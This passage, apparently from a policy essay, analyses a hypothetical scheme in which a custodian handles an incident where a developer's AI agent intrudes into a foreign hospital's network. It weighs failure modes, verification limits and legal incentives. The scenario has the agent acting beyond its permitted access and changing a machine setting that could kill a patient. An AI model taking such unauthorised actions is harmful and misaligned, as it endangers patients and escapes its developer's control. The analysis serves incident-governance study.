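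The simplest way for the arrangement to fail is for the developer never to notice. The hospital would then have to start the process with a tracing request, but many hospitals would assume they were dealing with ordinary criminals. State A might also forbid the developer to send technical details to a foreign body, as the United States briefly asked its companies to withhold models from Britain.

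The custodian can keep one of the locked items, the nine-day figure, from the developer's competitors but not from the victim. The hospital's own records show when the agent arrived, and State B knows when the warning came, so it can work out the nine days.

Even when everyone follows the rules, State B's intelligence service could study the workaround, find the flaw behind it, and exploit it against hospitals elsewhere before the vendor finishes the repair. Leaving out the workaround would protect those hospitals but deny help to the one that already has an intruder.

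The lack of inspectors most weakens the finding that the intrusion was an accident. The custodian can check the developer's logs against the hospital's for contradictions, and an evaluator can watch the agent run again, but the custodian cannot search State A's intelligence service for an order to attack the hospital.

In the worst case, a patient dies because the agent changed a setting on a machine. NASA's system gives pilots no protection after an accident, and State B would be unlikely to promise leniency to a foreign company over a death. The custodian would keep its file confidential, but State B's prosecutors would have the hospital's logs and would know from the emergency notice which company to pursue. A developer that suspected this on the Monday morning might call its lawyers before calling the custodian, while the agent was still in the hospital's network.
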